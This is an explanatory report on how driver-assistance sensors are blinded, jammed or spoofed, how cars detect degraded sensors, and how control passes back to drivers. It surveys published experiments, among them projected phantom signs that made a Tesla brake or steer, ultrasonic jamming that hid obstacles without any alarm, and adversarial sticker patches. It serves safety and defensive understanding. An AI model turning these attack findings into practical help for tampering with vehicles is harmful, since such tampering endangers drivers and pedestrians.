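# Interference with driver-assistance sensors and the handover of control to the driver

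## What do a car's driver-assistance sensors do, and what is a handover?

Driver-assistance systems warn of a hazard, brake or steer briefly to avoid one, or control a car's speed and steering for long stretches of a journey. All of them depend on measurements of the car's surroundings from cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and, in a few models, lidar (a laser range-finder). When something interferes with those measurements, the systems that use them work badly or stop, and the driver has to take over more of the driving, sometimes at short notice. This transfer of control from the car back to the driver is called a handover.

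Mud, fog, low sun and deliberate interference all spoil sensor measurements. An attacker can blind or jam a sensor by swamping it with light, sound or radio energy, spoof it with a false signal that looks genuine, or put up an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to make image-recognition software misread a scene. The driver usually cannot tell which of these has happened. The car may show a message on the dashboard, sound a chime, stop assisting with steering, or give no sign at all. Few experiments study attacks and drivers together, so much of the evidence about drivers comes from bad weather, ordinary malfunctions and false alarms, and applies to attacks only indirectly.

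### What each sensor measures

A camera records light, and software then picks out objects, traffic signs and lane markings from the image. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of how cars combine their sensors, rates this as the camera's great strength. But a camera's performance depends on lighting, weather, obstruction and calibration, according to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) rates cameras "moderate" for distance accuracy, compared with "high" for radar and "very high" for lidar.

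Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to work out an object's distance, direction and speed. This suits it to adaptive cruise control, which holds a set gap to the car in front. Radar keeps working in rain, fog and snow, but the picture it produces is coarse. *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (2026) lists three inherent limits: poor angular resolution, echoes that arrive by indirect paths, and interference from other radars. Interference from other radars can occur without an attacker, and it grows as radar-equipped cars go from a minority on the road to a majority.

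Ultrasonic sensors use sound to measure short distances. They are cheap, and carmakers use them for parking and for detecting nearby obstacles. Lidar times the return of laser pulses, or measures the shift in their phase, to build a three-dimensional cloud of points around the vehicle. It measures distance very precisely, but it costs more than the other sensors, records few points from distant objects, and works poorly in heavy rain and fog.

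Most functions can work with more than one of these sensor types. Adaptive cruise control may use radar, a camera or lidar, and automatic emergency braking commonly uses radar, a camera or both. Lane centring relies heavily on the camera because lanes are marked mostly with paint. Carmakers differ in which sensors they fit. The BMW 7 Series with an automated motorway feature carried all four types, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, whereas Tesla stopped fitting radar to new cars in 2021 and moved towards cameras alone. The same dazzling light may therefore disable a single function in one car and nearly all of them in another.

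*Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) divides the process between sensor and steering wheel into sensing, perception, planning and actuation. The car collects data, uses software to interpret it and choose a path, then steers and brakes. Blinding or jamming a sensor disrupts the first stage. An adversarial patch misleads the perception software while the camera keeps working normally, so a check on the camera alone would not detect it.

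### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the standard vocabulary for describing how a person and a car divide the work of driving. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels from Level 0, where the driver does all the sustained driving, to Level 5, where the car can drive anywhere a person could. The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one car can offer a Level 2 feature on the open motorway and a Level 3 feature in a traffic jam. The scale covers only sustained automation, so it excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment but may depend on the same camera as lane keeping.

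At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and stay responsible throughout. SAE International's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), counts a person using such a feature as driving, even with hands off the wheel or feet off the pedals. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the driver's role as "you drive, you monitor". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade body, adds in its own *Levels of Automation* that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". By that description, a Level 2 system can stop steering without alerting the driver and still do everything the level requires.

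At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives itself within set conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. SAE International calls this readiness to respond "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring by comparing it to responding to a fire alarm without having watched the alarm. The driver must also respond to failures that anyone in the seat would feel, such as a burst tyre. The car must handle everything else, including detecting its own sensor failures and requesting a takeover in good time. If it fails to detect that its camera has been blinded, there may be nobody watching the road.

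NHTSA describes Level 3 technology as not widely available to consumers, and the market has lately shrunk. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, BMW's version cost an extra 6,000 euros and let drivers turn to other activities at up to 60 km/h on motorways with separated carriageways. Following Mercedes-Benz, BMW planned to drop it from the revised 7 Series due in late April 2026. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes the decision to high cost and too few situations in which drivers could use the system. Both companies turned instead to "Level 2+", an industry label for more capable systems that the driver must still supervise. A driver who meets a sensor fault on the road today is therefore almost certainly driving at Level 2 or below, and research on Level 3 handovers should be applied to that driver with caution.

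### The stages of a handover

Suppose a Level 2 car is heading into a low sun on a motorway. The first stage is **degraded sensing**, in which glare washes out the camera image and the lane lines lose contrast. The driver may notice nothing yet, because software can bridge a short gap by other means, such as following the car ahead or consulting a digital map. The second stage is **detection**, when the car's checks on its own sensors (degradation detection) show that the image is no longer good enough. The car then gives an **alert** by light, sound or vibration.

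The **driver's response** consists of several quick, partly overlapping steps. The driver looks up if necessary, works out what the alert means, finds the wheel and pedals, and steers or brakes. Takeover time, the usual measure of this response, runs from the takeover request, or from a visible failure if no request comes, to the first effective control input. The handover continues after that input, since a startled driver can grab the wheel within a second and swerve into the next lane. It ends with **stable manual control**, when the driver is steadily holding the lane and the gap to the vehicle ahead and knows what the surrounding traffic is doing.

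Real handovers often skip a stage. In a silent failure, the car neither detects the problem nor alerts the driver, who has to notice that the car is drifting. Sometimes the driver doesn't respond, and the car may then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is an automatic slowdown or stop. According to a summary on MarkLines, an automotive information service, UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping at Level 3, requires the car to be able to make such a stop. It also requires any built-in screen the driver was using for something else to switch that content off when the car asks the driver to take over.

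### Message, request, disengagement

People who report that "the system gave up" may be describing any of three quite different events.

An information message reports a condition, such as a camera with a restricted view, and the car may keep steering. If a failure affects only some features, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving Level 2 systems, allows the others to keep running, provided the display shows the driver which features are still available or which have been lost.

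A takeover request is a signal for the driver to resume control. SAE International uses the term "request to intervene" only for Level 3, and the term in the UN rules for Level 3 lane keeping is "transition demand". "Takeover request" covers both, as well as the prompts to take the wheel in Level 2 cars.

In an abrupt disengagement, the automation stops without useful notice. Two examples from SAE International show how this differs from a request to take over. In the first, a camera fault leaves a Level 1 steering feature unable to detect lane markings reliably. A message appears in the centre console just as the feature switches off, too late to prepare the driver, who must steer immediately. In the second, a radar fails in a Level 3 car. The car issues a request to take over, slows down, and keeps driving for several seconds in the meantime.

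UNECE counts sensor blockage as a failure that a Level 2 system must be able to detect, and wants assistance to fade gradually where that is safe. Designers are therefore supposed to avoid a sudden cut-out, though they cannot always rule it out. A disengagement is the moment the automation stops controlling the car. Drivers cause many disengagements by touching the brake, so a count of disengagements is not a count of faults. In Regulation 171, however, "driver disengagement" means the system's finding that the driver is currently unable to supervise.

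### Four outcomes, and an alert that is true but unwelcome

Any warning system has four possible outcomes, because the condition it looks for is either present or absent and the system either sounds an alert or stays quiet. If a camera is blocked, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. If the lens is clear, an alert is a **false alarm** and silence is correct.

The proportions can be surprising when the condition is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's camera is blocked for one minute in every thousand. The detector catches 99% of the blocked minutes and wrongly sounds in 1% of the clear ones. Over 100,000 minutes of driving:

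| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Camera blocked (100 minutes)** | 99 hits | 1 miss |
| **Camera clear (99,900 minutes)** | 999 false alarms | 98,901 correct silences |

The detector is right 99% of the time whether the sensor is blocked or clear, yet only 99 of its 1,098 alerts are true, about one in eleven. An engineer can make it less sensitive. If it gave false alerts in only 0.1% of clear minutes and caught 90% of blockages, nearly half of its alerts would be true, but the misses would rise from one to ten. For a given sensor and method of checking it, fewer false alerts generally mean more misses.

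The table leaves out how the alert looks to the driver. Suppose someone shines a strong light into the front camera on a straight, empty road at night. The camera is blinded, so the alert is correct and counts as a hit in the table. But the driver looks up and sees a clear lane. This is an **unnecessary alert**, one that is correct but that the driver can see no need to act on.

A driver may well take an unnecessary alert, which correctly reports a blocked sensor when the driver doesn't need to know, for a false alarm, because the two are hard to tell apart from the driver's seat. Better detection reduces false alarms but not unnecessary alerts. It can even produce more unnecessary alerts, because it detects more real blockages on empty roads. To hold back a true alert, the car would have to determine that the driver doesn't need it, and the blinded camera may be one of the sensors it would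 use to do so. A road that looks empty to the driver can also have a bend two hundred metres ahead, where the loss of the camera will matter.

### What goes on in the driver

Four terms describe how a driver lives with such a system, and everyday speech tends to run them together.

*Trust* is the driver's expectation that the system will do its job in a situation where it might not. It is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in that situation. For example, a driver has calibrated trust if they let the car steer on a dry motorway but take the wheel when spray hides the lane lines. UNECE warns in the introduction to Regulation 171 that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it to always work, and the less closely they supervise it.

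*Compliance* is acting when an alert sounds, such as putting both hands on the wheel when the camera message appears. *Reliance* is staying passive when no alert sounds, such as entering a bend with a loose grip and assuming the car can follow the lane because no alert has sounded. These habits are separate, so a driver can ignore every alert and still assume that silence means all is well, which is especially dangerous when the car's camera is under attack.

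*Situation awareness* is perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. A driver who has it sees brake lights on the lorry ahead, understands that the gap is closing, and expects to have to slow down before the car on the left has passed. A driver who has been reading a message may have their hands on the wheel a moment after the alert without being aware of any of this. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on supervising these systems, estimates that a mentally absent supervisor can need tens of seconds to recover situation awareness, while a drive can go from normal to fatal in a few seconds. Both figures are rough, but the difference between them is large.

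Knowing what the traffic is doing is also different from knowing what the car is doing. A driver can understand the traffic perfectly yet wrongly believe that the car is still steering. In its technical report on takeovers, the international standards body ISO (2020) lists awareness of the system's operating mode under a separate heading from situation awareness. The car cannot easily check either kind of awareness. Driver-monitoring equipment can track the driver's eyes and hands, but UNECE concedes that such equipment cannot at present directly assess whether the driver is mentally focused on the road.

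## How does a car detect that a sensor is blocked, blinded or failing?

A car has no independent view of the road to compare with its camera image, so its software looks for signs of trouble, such as a voltage outside the normal range, an image without sharp edges, or a radar that has received no echoes for some time. Carmakers publish little about which signs their production cars use. Most of what outsiders know comes from patents, research papers and owner's manuals, though a patent doesn't prove that any car on the road uses the method it describes.

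### Checks on the hardware

The simplest checks are on-board diagnostics that look for electrical faults, such as a lost power supply or a broken data connection. When they find one, the car may store a trouble code for the workshop, and it typically shows a warning light or message, according to *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025). Another common check is temperature. Honda uses a message to warn drivers that some assistance systems cannot operate because of the camera's temperature. Subaru's EyeSight, which uses a pair of cameras, pauses in very hot or cold conditions and resumes when the temperature returns to the working range, according to its manual.

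A missing supply voltage is unambiguous, so these checks rarely mislead. But they don't detect problems outside the sensor's housing. A camera with mud on its lens passes because it has power, the right temperature and a working data link, and it still transmits thirty images a second even though the mud blocks its view. A sensor that points slightly the wrong way can pass too. Stowe and colleagues warn that a minor collision or a new windscreen can disturb a sensor's aim, and that the car may give no warning because it finds nothing wrong with the sensor itself.

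### Dirt and glare on a camera

Software has to examine the camera image to find mud or glare. A dazzled image has large areas at maximum brightness. A fogged one has low contrast and few sharp edges, and a splash of dirt stays in the same place while the road moves behind it. Measuring these signs takes little computation, but a snowfield or a blank concrete wall also has low contrast and few edges. Researchers have therefore trained classifiers on images in which people have marked the dirty areas.

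*SoilingNet* (2019), from the car-parts supplier Valeo, divides the image into tiles and classifies each one. Its successor, *TiledSoilingNet* (2020), uses much smaller tiles and estimates how much of each one the dirt covers. The position of the dirt matters as much as the amount, because a splash that does little harm over the sky can disable lane centring if the same splash covers the lane line.

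In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) classified individual pixels. Their best network got 94.0% of them right, compared with 87.4% for *TiledSoilingNet*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Valeo used 76,448 images and had released only 5,000 of them to the public. Beránek and colleagues found near-identical frames of the same scene in both the training and test parts of the public set, which inflates the score of any network tested on it. They also found 685 images with plainly wrong labels.

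Even if the 94% figure were reliable, it would be a poor guide to how often drivers get false alarms, because only 39% of the pixels in that collection are clear and lenses in ordinary driving are far cleaner.

### A radar that receives no echoes

A front radar usually sits behind the bumper or grille, where the driver may not notice ice or grime building up. The car can't reliably conclude that the radar is blocked just because it detects nothing. Fetterman, Ru and colleagues (2026) note in *Apparatus and Method for Detecting Radar Sensor Blockage Using Machine Learning* that a healthy radar also detects almost nothing in a desert or on a bridge surrounded by water.

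Engineers have proposed several ways round this. *Detecting Radar Blockage Based on Drive History* (Elwart, Mills and Spero, 2015), a Ford patent application, checks whether the return signal is weaker than a threshold, but also considers the history of the drive before deciding whether the radar is blocked. *System and method for detecting blockage in an automotive radar* (Millar and Insana, 2018) uses the echoes of stationary objects along the road, which form a recognisable pattern as the car passes them. If the pattern fades, something is probably covering the radar. *Statistical Approach for Automotive Radar Self-Diagnostics* (Petrov, Krasnov and Yarovoy) relies on recurring objects, such as lampposts, and can take account of a film of water or dirt on the bumper. All of these methods have less data to use on an empty road.

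Fetterman and colleagues instead train a model on many features of radar echoes, recorded when the engineers knew whether the radar was blocked. The model then uses new echoes to classify the radar as blocked, partly blocked or clear. The "partly blocked" category is useful because a radar with a thin layer of slush may still detect a lorry but miss a motorcycle.

### Comparing sensors, and comparing moments

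Where a camera and a radar cover the same stretch of road, the car can check one against the other. If the radar tracks a lorry 40 metres ahead while the camera software reports an empty lane, one of them is wrong, and the car can detect the problem even though neither sensor has failed its own tests. Carmakers' suppliers and universities have worked on this for years. Gavriilidis, Müller and colleagues (2012) combined camera and radar information to find blockages in *Sensor system blockage detection for night time headlight control*.

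A car that detects a disagreement between its sensors must still determine which one is unreliable. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes that software in future designs estimate each sensor's uncertainty separately and track how far the camera and radar distance estimates diverge. The software could then give the less reliable sensor less weight or, if the degradation is severe, switch to the other one.

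Software can also check a single sensor's measurements against its earlier ones. It predicts the next measurement from the previous ones and can flag a physically impossible change, such as a car ahead going from 40 metres away to 15 in a tenth of a second, or a parked van vanishing between two frames. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, cites PhyScout, a 2024 detector that looks for inconsistencies in both space and time. Comparison over time works best on sudden changes, because a gradual one, such as fog thickening over ten minutes, produces no suspicious jump between frames.

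### From a score to an alert

Most of these checks produce a score, such as 35% of the image covered by dirt. The car needs a rule for turning that score into an alert, and the first part of the rule is a threshold. *System and method for detecting blockage in an automotive radar* claims comparing each of several quality measures with its own threshold, then sending a signal to the driver's display if the radar is blocked.

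The second part is persistence, which means the software may wait for several bad frames in a row before it flags a problem, because a bridge or a wiper blade can spoil a camera's image for a moment. At 30 frames a second, a rule that requires 15 consecutive bad frames adds half a second, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 14 metres.

That is the best case, in which the detector recognises every bad frame. If it misses one, the count starts again. The table below shows how quickly the delay can grow, although its detection rates are invented and it treats each frame as an independent trial, which real frames are not. Each entry is the distance a car travels at 100 km/h between the start of the blockage and the alert.

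| Consecutive bad frames required | Every bad frame recognised | 95% recognised (average) | 80% recognised (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 5 m | 5 m | 9 m |
| **15** | 14 m | 21 m | 127 m |
| **30** | 28 m | 68 m | 3.7 km |

A lens thick with mud belongs in the first column. A half-dirty lens, or low sun flickering through trees, belongs further right, where a strict rule can take so long to respond that it in practice misses the problem. The shadow of a bridge ten metres wide lasts about eleven frames at this speed. If the detector mistakes it for a blockage, the loose five-frame rule raises a false alarm, but the strict 15-frame rule does not. To avoid restarting the count after a good frame, some designs require a certain number of bad results within a set time, consecutive or not.

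The car must then show the driver a message. According to Nissan's 2025 manual for the Leaf, when snow or dirt covers the windscreen, the car displays "Temporarily Disabled Camera Blocked" and the traffic-sign feature switches off. When strong light shines on the front of the car, the emergency braking system displays "Currently Unavailable Poor Visibility". The manual also lists a fogged or dirty windscreen as a possible cause of this second message, so the wording doesn't reliably identify the problem.

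Tesla's manual lists dirt, rain, fog, snow, sunlight, glare from another light source, and condensation under one heading, "Camera blocked or blinded", according to an owner who quotes it in the forum thread *Door Pillar Cameras Blinded. Customer Service Problem*. Tesla's alerts do differ by function and duration, according to copies of their texts on Tessie, a tracking service for Tesla owners. *APP_w304_lssCamBlockedStatus* concerns lane-departure and side-collision features and lasts until every camera is clear. *APP_w210_camObstrcted* appears when a driver tries to switch on Autopilot, Tesla's steering and speed control, with a forward camera blocked, and clears after five seconds. A persistent blockage has a separate alert, *APP_w334_frontCameraOccluded*, with a request to inspect the camera housing.

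Finally, the car must decide whether to keep assisting the driver. *SoilingNet* describes the crudest option, which is to switch off every camera function at the first sign of dirt. The car can instead treat the camera's output as less reliable, or keep using the clean parts of the image. It can also wash the lens. The system also needs a rule for restarting, because one that stopped and restarted with every patch of glare would be worse than one that stayed off. Subaru's system restarts only after conditions have improved and the driver has driven on for a while.

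### Three cars with a degraded radar

Stowe and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested this for NHTSA on three production cars. They fixed panels in front of the radars to imitate road grime and poor bumper repairs, left the cameras uncovered, and drove at 25 mph towards a soft dummy car.

In the first car, several of the panels stopped both the collision warning and the automatic emergency braking from working. When the researchers repeated the test with the worst panel, the car reported a fault only after about three runs, or roughly 15 minutes. A driver of such a car could go a whole commute without emergency braking before a warning light came on.

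The third car issued warnings during the tests, although its emergency braking worked every time. The second car never issued a warning, which counts as a miss given the state of its radar, but its emergency braking also worked every time. Adaptive cruise control kept working in all three cars. Stowe and colleagues attribute this mainly to the combination of radar and camera data and to the longer time the car has to track a vehicle ahead.

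Three cars are too few to show how common each pattern is, but they do show that a sensor alert and the loss of a function can each occur without the other. Persistence may also explain some unexpected test results. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, requires its testers to keep the front radar fully covered throughout a test so that the car's blockage detection does not reset.

### Why a blinded sensor is easier to catch than a deceived one

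Engineers designed most of these checks to detect dirt, weather and wear, which all reduce the information a sensor provides. Blinding and jamming have the same effect. A laser aimed at a camera lens saturates the image much as low sun does, so a glare detector can detect it without identifying it as an attack. A weak or intermittent beam is harder to detect, for the reasons in the table.

Spoofing adds information, so a false echo makes a radar look healthier if the car takes a lack of detections to mean that the sensor is blocked. An adversarial patch passes every check on image quality because it misleads the software rather than the camera.

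A car has little chance of detecting a plausible false signal unless it compares readings between sensors or over time. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) rates checking one measurement against another among the best defences, but adds that an attacker who understands how the measurements relate can make the false ones agree. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its method, which compares radio messages from other vehicles with the car's sensor readings and works as long as the attacker cannot falsify both.

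Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false objects into the camera images and lidar data of 400 recorded street scenes, and a current perception model classed them as real in 85.5% of cases. The test simulated the sensor data and used no attack equipment or car. Producing two signals that line up in three dimensions on a moving vehicle would be much harder, so 85.5% is not an estimate of the danger on the road. The result does undermine the idea that agreement between sensors proves both are right.

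Tampering with the sensor itself can also defeat the hardware checks. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a lidar running an attacker's software can keep publishing plausible measurements. The paper therefore ranks comparison with other sensors as a secondary defence, after measures to ensure that the sensor runs only software approved by its maker.

### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor

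The case for using cameras alone is mainly cost and simplicity. There are fewer parts to buy, align and keep clean. The software also never has to resolve conflicts between camera and radar data, which is an advantage because a false radar echo can make a car brake unnecessarily. A camera-only car can still compare overlapping views with one another, and each view with the previous frame.

But cameras have weaknesses in common. Low sun dazzles every camera that faces it, and Tesla warns that condensation inside the camera enclosures can restrict some or all Autopilot features. A camera-only car has no other type of sensor to check its images against, so it depends heavily on its ability to recognise a bad image. NHTSA has investigated how well Tesla's cars do this.

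Having several kinds of sensor helps because they seldom fail together. Volvo Cars' *Radar detection and limitations* explains that radar works equally well in sunshine and complete darkness. Glare that blinds the camera therefore does not affect the radar, which can keep a safe gap to the car in front while the driver takes over the steering. Disagreement between the camera and the radar is also a warning sign.

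Extra sensors help less if the software relies heavily on one of them. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* found that attacks on the camera substantially degraded a combined system's object detection, while attacks on the radar degraded it less. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) interfered with the cameras of two experimental driving programs but not with their other sensors. The programs' driving scores, which combine distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences, fell by up to 99%. Combining sensors therefore seems better for detecting faults, but only when the software compares the readings before it blends them. Blending can also keep a function working so smoothly that the driver never learns a sensor has failed.

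### Detectors built for deliberate interference

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector. It compares images from three overlapping cameras, taken at two moments a twentieth of a second apart, and checks them for inconsistencies. It then labels the scene as normal or as one of three attacks (blur, electromagnetic distortion, or ghost objects added to the image). They report that it is faster and more accurate than existing detectors. However, they tested it only in a driving simulator, and it may do worse on attacks it wasn't trained to recognize.

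*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an experiment in which a laser was used to blind the depth camera of a QCar, a small research vehicle. The experimenters recorded when the laser was on, which gave them a reliable record for judging an anomaly detector. This test was more realistic than a simulation, but a QCar lacks a production car's sensors and windscreen.

A promising way to detect lidar spoofing is to check the raw returning signal. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) notes that commercial lidars typically don't make this signal available, and proposes a defence that needs only the standard output. This defence protects the car's estimate of its own position, whereas most earlier ones protect object detection.

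Instead of raising an alert, *AdROD* (2026) aims to recover objects that an adversarial patch has hidden from the software. It first tested an unprotected detector by driving a camera towards a stop sign bearing a patch. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres away, succeeded 78% of the time between 12 and 8 metres, and always succeeded between 8 and 4 metres. *AdROD* has also had some testing outside the laboratory, in an independent security trial that filmed a vehicle moving at 20 km/h.

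Those distances leave little time for a detector that waits for a problem to persist. At 50 km/h, a car travels from 12 to 4 metres away in under 0.6 seconds. With a camera running at 30 frames a second, a 15-frame rule would trigger an alert about five metres before the sign at the earliest. Shortening the wait brings back the false alarms. The camera produces 108,000 frames an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags one clean frame in a thousand would flag 108 clean frames an hour.

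## Which kinds of interference trigger a warning, and which go unnoticed?

A car detects a blinded or jammed sensor more easily than a deceived one, but it doesn't always warn the driver. Security researchers usually sort attacks by the sensor they target or by what they aim to do. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020), for instance, sorts them by whether they hide objects, add false ones, make software misclassify objects, or fake a signal, such as one used for satellite positioning.

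For the driver, it is more useful to group interference by its result. The car may report a fault or hand back control. It may warn of, brake for or display something that isn't there. It may miss something real while the dashboard looks normal. Or someone may have tampered with the messages inside the car, making the dashboard unreliable. One technique can lead to several of these results because two cars can process the same bad signal differently.

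### A lost sensor and a warning

A car's camera adjusts its exposure automatically, but a light too strong for that adjustment blinds it. In 2015 Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, tested this in a laboratory on a Mobileye C2-270, a windscreen camera system that warns drivers about pedestrians, short gaps and lane departures. A strong beam aimed at the lens hid the scene behind the light. In a bright room, most of their other lights had little effect because the camera had already adapted to the brightness. In the dark, suddenly switching on a light left the image almost blank until the light went off about five seconds later. The picture returned 0.3 seconds after that.

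The light was never more than two metres from the camera, and no car was involved. Petit and colleagues compared images rather than dashboard messages, so the experiment shows that a camera can lose its picture but does not show whether the driver would have received an alert. They expected short bursts of light to be harder for a system to detect than a steady beam, which makes sense if the software registers a problem only after several bad frames in a row.

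A year later, Yan, Xu and Liu reported similar results from their own bench test in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*. A direct beam blinded a camera completely for about three seconds. At very short range it permanently damaged the image sensor, and they suggest that the laser in another vehicle's lidar could cause such damage by accident. The driver would presumably face a camera fault that cleaning could not clear.

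According to Futurism's *Tesla Hacked*, a press account of the same research, blinding the camera on a Tesla only switched Autopilot off and returned control to the driver. If so, this is a clear case of an attack that ends in a disengagement. But the researchers' own paper describes only a bench test of the camera, so the claim rests on a press account. It is plausible, since Tesla has alerts for a blinded camera, but the evidence is too weak to support firm conclusions.

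Covering a sensor has the same effect as blinding it. The review *Overview of Sensing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Technologies* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes both lens obstruction and intense light as easy to detect. However, one car in the radar tests for NHTSA took about 15 minutes to report its obstructed radar, which is a reason for caution about "easy". The driver can at least find a cover by getting out and looking.

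Lidar is less predictable. Modas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a strong light blinded a lidar in all or part of its field of view, and a weak one scattered false points through the scene. A car could treat the blinding as a fault and the false points as obstacles, even though only the strength of the light differed.

### False obstacles and false signs

If a false signal reaches a radar, lidar or ultrasonic sensor when a real echo could arrive, the sensor may treat it as an echo and report an object.

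Petit and colleagues demonstrated this with a lidar whose pulses carried no code to distinguish them from copies. The lidar faced a real wall one metre away but also reported copies of it at about 40, 50 and 70 metres. Its tracking software labelled the copies as large unknown objects and sometimes as cars, but couldn't follow them. In under half a second it identified a single false wall as three new objects in turn, an inconsistency that a check over time could catch. The copies also appeared behind the real wall, where they would hardly matter to a driver.

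Later researchers created false objects closer to the car. Modas and colleagues cite an attack that created a false "vehicle" five metres ahead 75% of the time, and Li and colleagues cite a simulation in which a false lidar obstacle made a car brake hard. Radar is naturally somewhat protected, because a false echo from a neighbouring lane tends to come from the wrong angle and the car may be able to reject it.

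When Yan and colleagues sent false echoes to the parking sensors of a Tesla Model S, the display showed obstacles where there were none, though mostly the readings fluctuated. Futurism adds that the car would not park because of an imaginary obstacle. The radar was harder to deceive. At best, the interference made the displayed distance to another vehicle change periodically. A driver would see a flickering number or an obstacle in an empty space, which looks odd but does not identify a faulty sensor.

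An ordinary picture can mislead a camera system. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) tested a Mobileye 630 PRO, an add-on camera and display that alerts the driver but cannot steer or brake. They drove a Renault Captur fitted with the device through a city while a colleague projected a false speed-limit sign. The device displayed 90 km/h on a road with a limit of 30. The sign had to appear for only a fraction of a second, so a driver could easily miss it.

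Nassi and colleagues showed the system 21 speeds, nearly all chosen because they don't appear on real signs. It ignored 15 and displayed the rest, mostly as a different and more common limit, such as 80 for a sign that read 88 and 110 for one that read 190. A driver on a city street will probably distrust a limit of 90, but an error of 10 or 20 km/h on an unfamiliar road would be much harder to spot. The experiment did not test whether drivers noticed the wrong limits.

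In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems, 2020), the same group then presented flat images to the Mobileye and to a Tesla Model X, a car that acts on what its camera detects. The systems treated these phantoms as real. They issued notices about false road signs, braked and steered into the lane of oncoming traffic. The Mobileye cannot control a car, so the braking and steering must have come from the Tesla.

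In a later version of the work, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues obtained the effect on two generations of Tesla hardware with images that lasted only a few milliseconds. In a demonstration outside the laboratory, they hid a false road sign in an advertisement on a digital billboard, and Autopilot stopped the car suddenly in the middle of a road. Tesla was still fitting radar to new cars at the time. A picture of a pedestrian doesn't return the radar echo of a real one, so the software apparently acted on the camera image without requiring confirmation from the radar.

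These demonstrations show that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how often it would. When a car brakes for a phantom, it gives no sensor-fault alert because no sensor has failed. The driver feels the car slow down, perhaps hears a collision warning, and sees an empty road. A stray radar echo or an ordinary software error would feel the same, so the driver can't tell what caused the braking.

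### Missing obstacles and no warning

In their traffic scenarios, Li and colleagues assumed that a car detects jamming because the sensor receives nothing useful, and that the car then warns the driver, who takes over after a reaction time. They also assumed that spoofing produces no warning. These assumptions are reasonable for a traffic model, but the experiments of Yan and colleagues contradict the one about jamming.

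Researchers first tested eight separate ultrasonic sensors in a laboratory, using noise to drown out the echoes. Some sensors registered the noise as an echo and reported an obstacle within ten centimetres. Others treated it as background noise and raised their detection threshold above it, which also shut out the real echoes, so they reported that the space was clear.

The researchers then jammed the sensors of popular Audi, Volkswagen, Tesla and Ford models, each of which had already detected a real obstacle in front of it. The cars stopped detecting the obstacle and gave no alarm. Yan and colleagues think the cause is the threshold design, which is meant to keep ordinary noise from setting off false alarms. If they are right, the carmakers had accepted more missed obstacles in exchange for fewer false alarms, and an attacker could exploit that.

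Whenever the jamming began, the Tesla's screen switched from showing the distances around the car to its default display of tyre pressures, and it switched back when the jamming stopped. An attentive driver might have wondered why, but nothing on the screen explained the change. In the self-parking and summon modes, where the car moves by itself at low speed, the jammed car drove into obstacles.

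Yan and colleagues also report no fault message in their radar test. They parked the Tesla two to three metres behind a cart, which the dashboard displayed as a vehicle ahead. When they jammed the radar, the vehicle disappeared from the dashboard, so the display would have looked to a driver as it does when the lane is empty. The vehicle reappeared when they stopped jamming. They got the same result many times, with Autopilot on and off, though the jamming worked over a greater distance and a wider angle with Autopilot on.

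Sophos' *Tesla Model S's autopilot can be blinded with off-the-shelf hardware* (2016) reports Tesla's response that the attacks could not be reproduced outside the laboratory. The researchers did work outdoors on a real car, but in the radar test it stood still, with laboratory instruments a few metres in front of it. Nassi and colleagues later judged that nobody could carry out these attacks on a car in normal traffic. Tesla's objection therefore seems reasonable for the open road, but not for parking, where cars are slow and the obstacle may be a person. Even ordinary parking sensors can disturb one another. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites a simulation in which sensors facing each other substantially disrupted the readings.

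Satellite positioning can also go wrong without the driver noticing. Modas and colleagues mention simulated attacks that shifted a receiver's position by hundreds of kilometres, which a driver would notice on the map at once. Deng and colleagues describe an attack that shifts the position only slightly, so that the navigation system works out a wrong route. Lane centring can also be misled unnoticed, as researchers have done with a patch that looks like dirt on the road.

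Traffic signs have attracted the most research of this kind, because a pattern of stickers can hide a sign from software while people can still read it easily. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, a 2019 study, claimed the first successful attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. Its modified signs consistently misled the car in real driving conditions. However, the result came from one system, and other researchers mostly tested their attacks on academic software.

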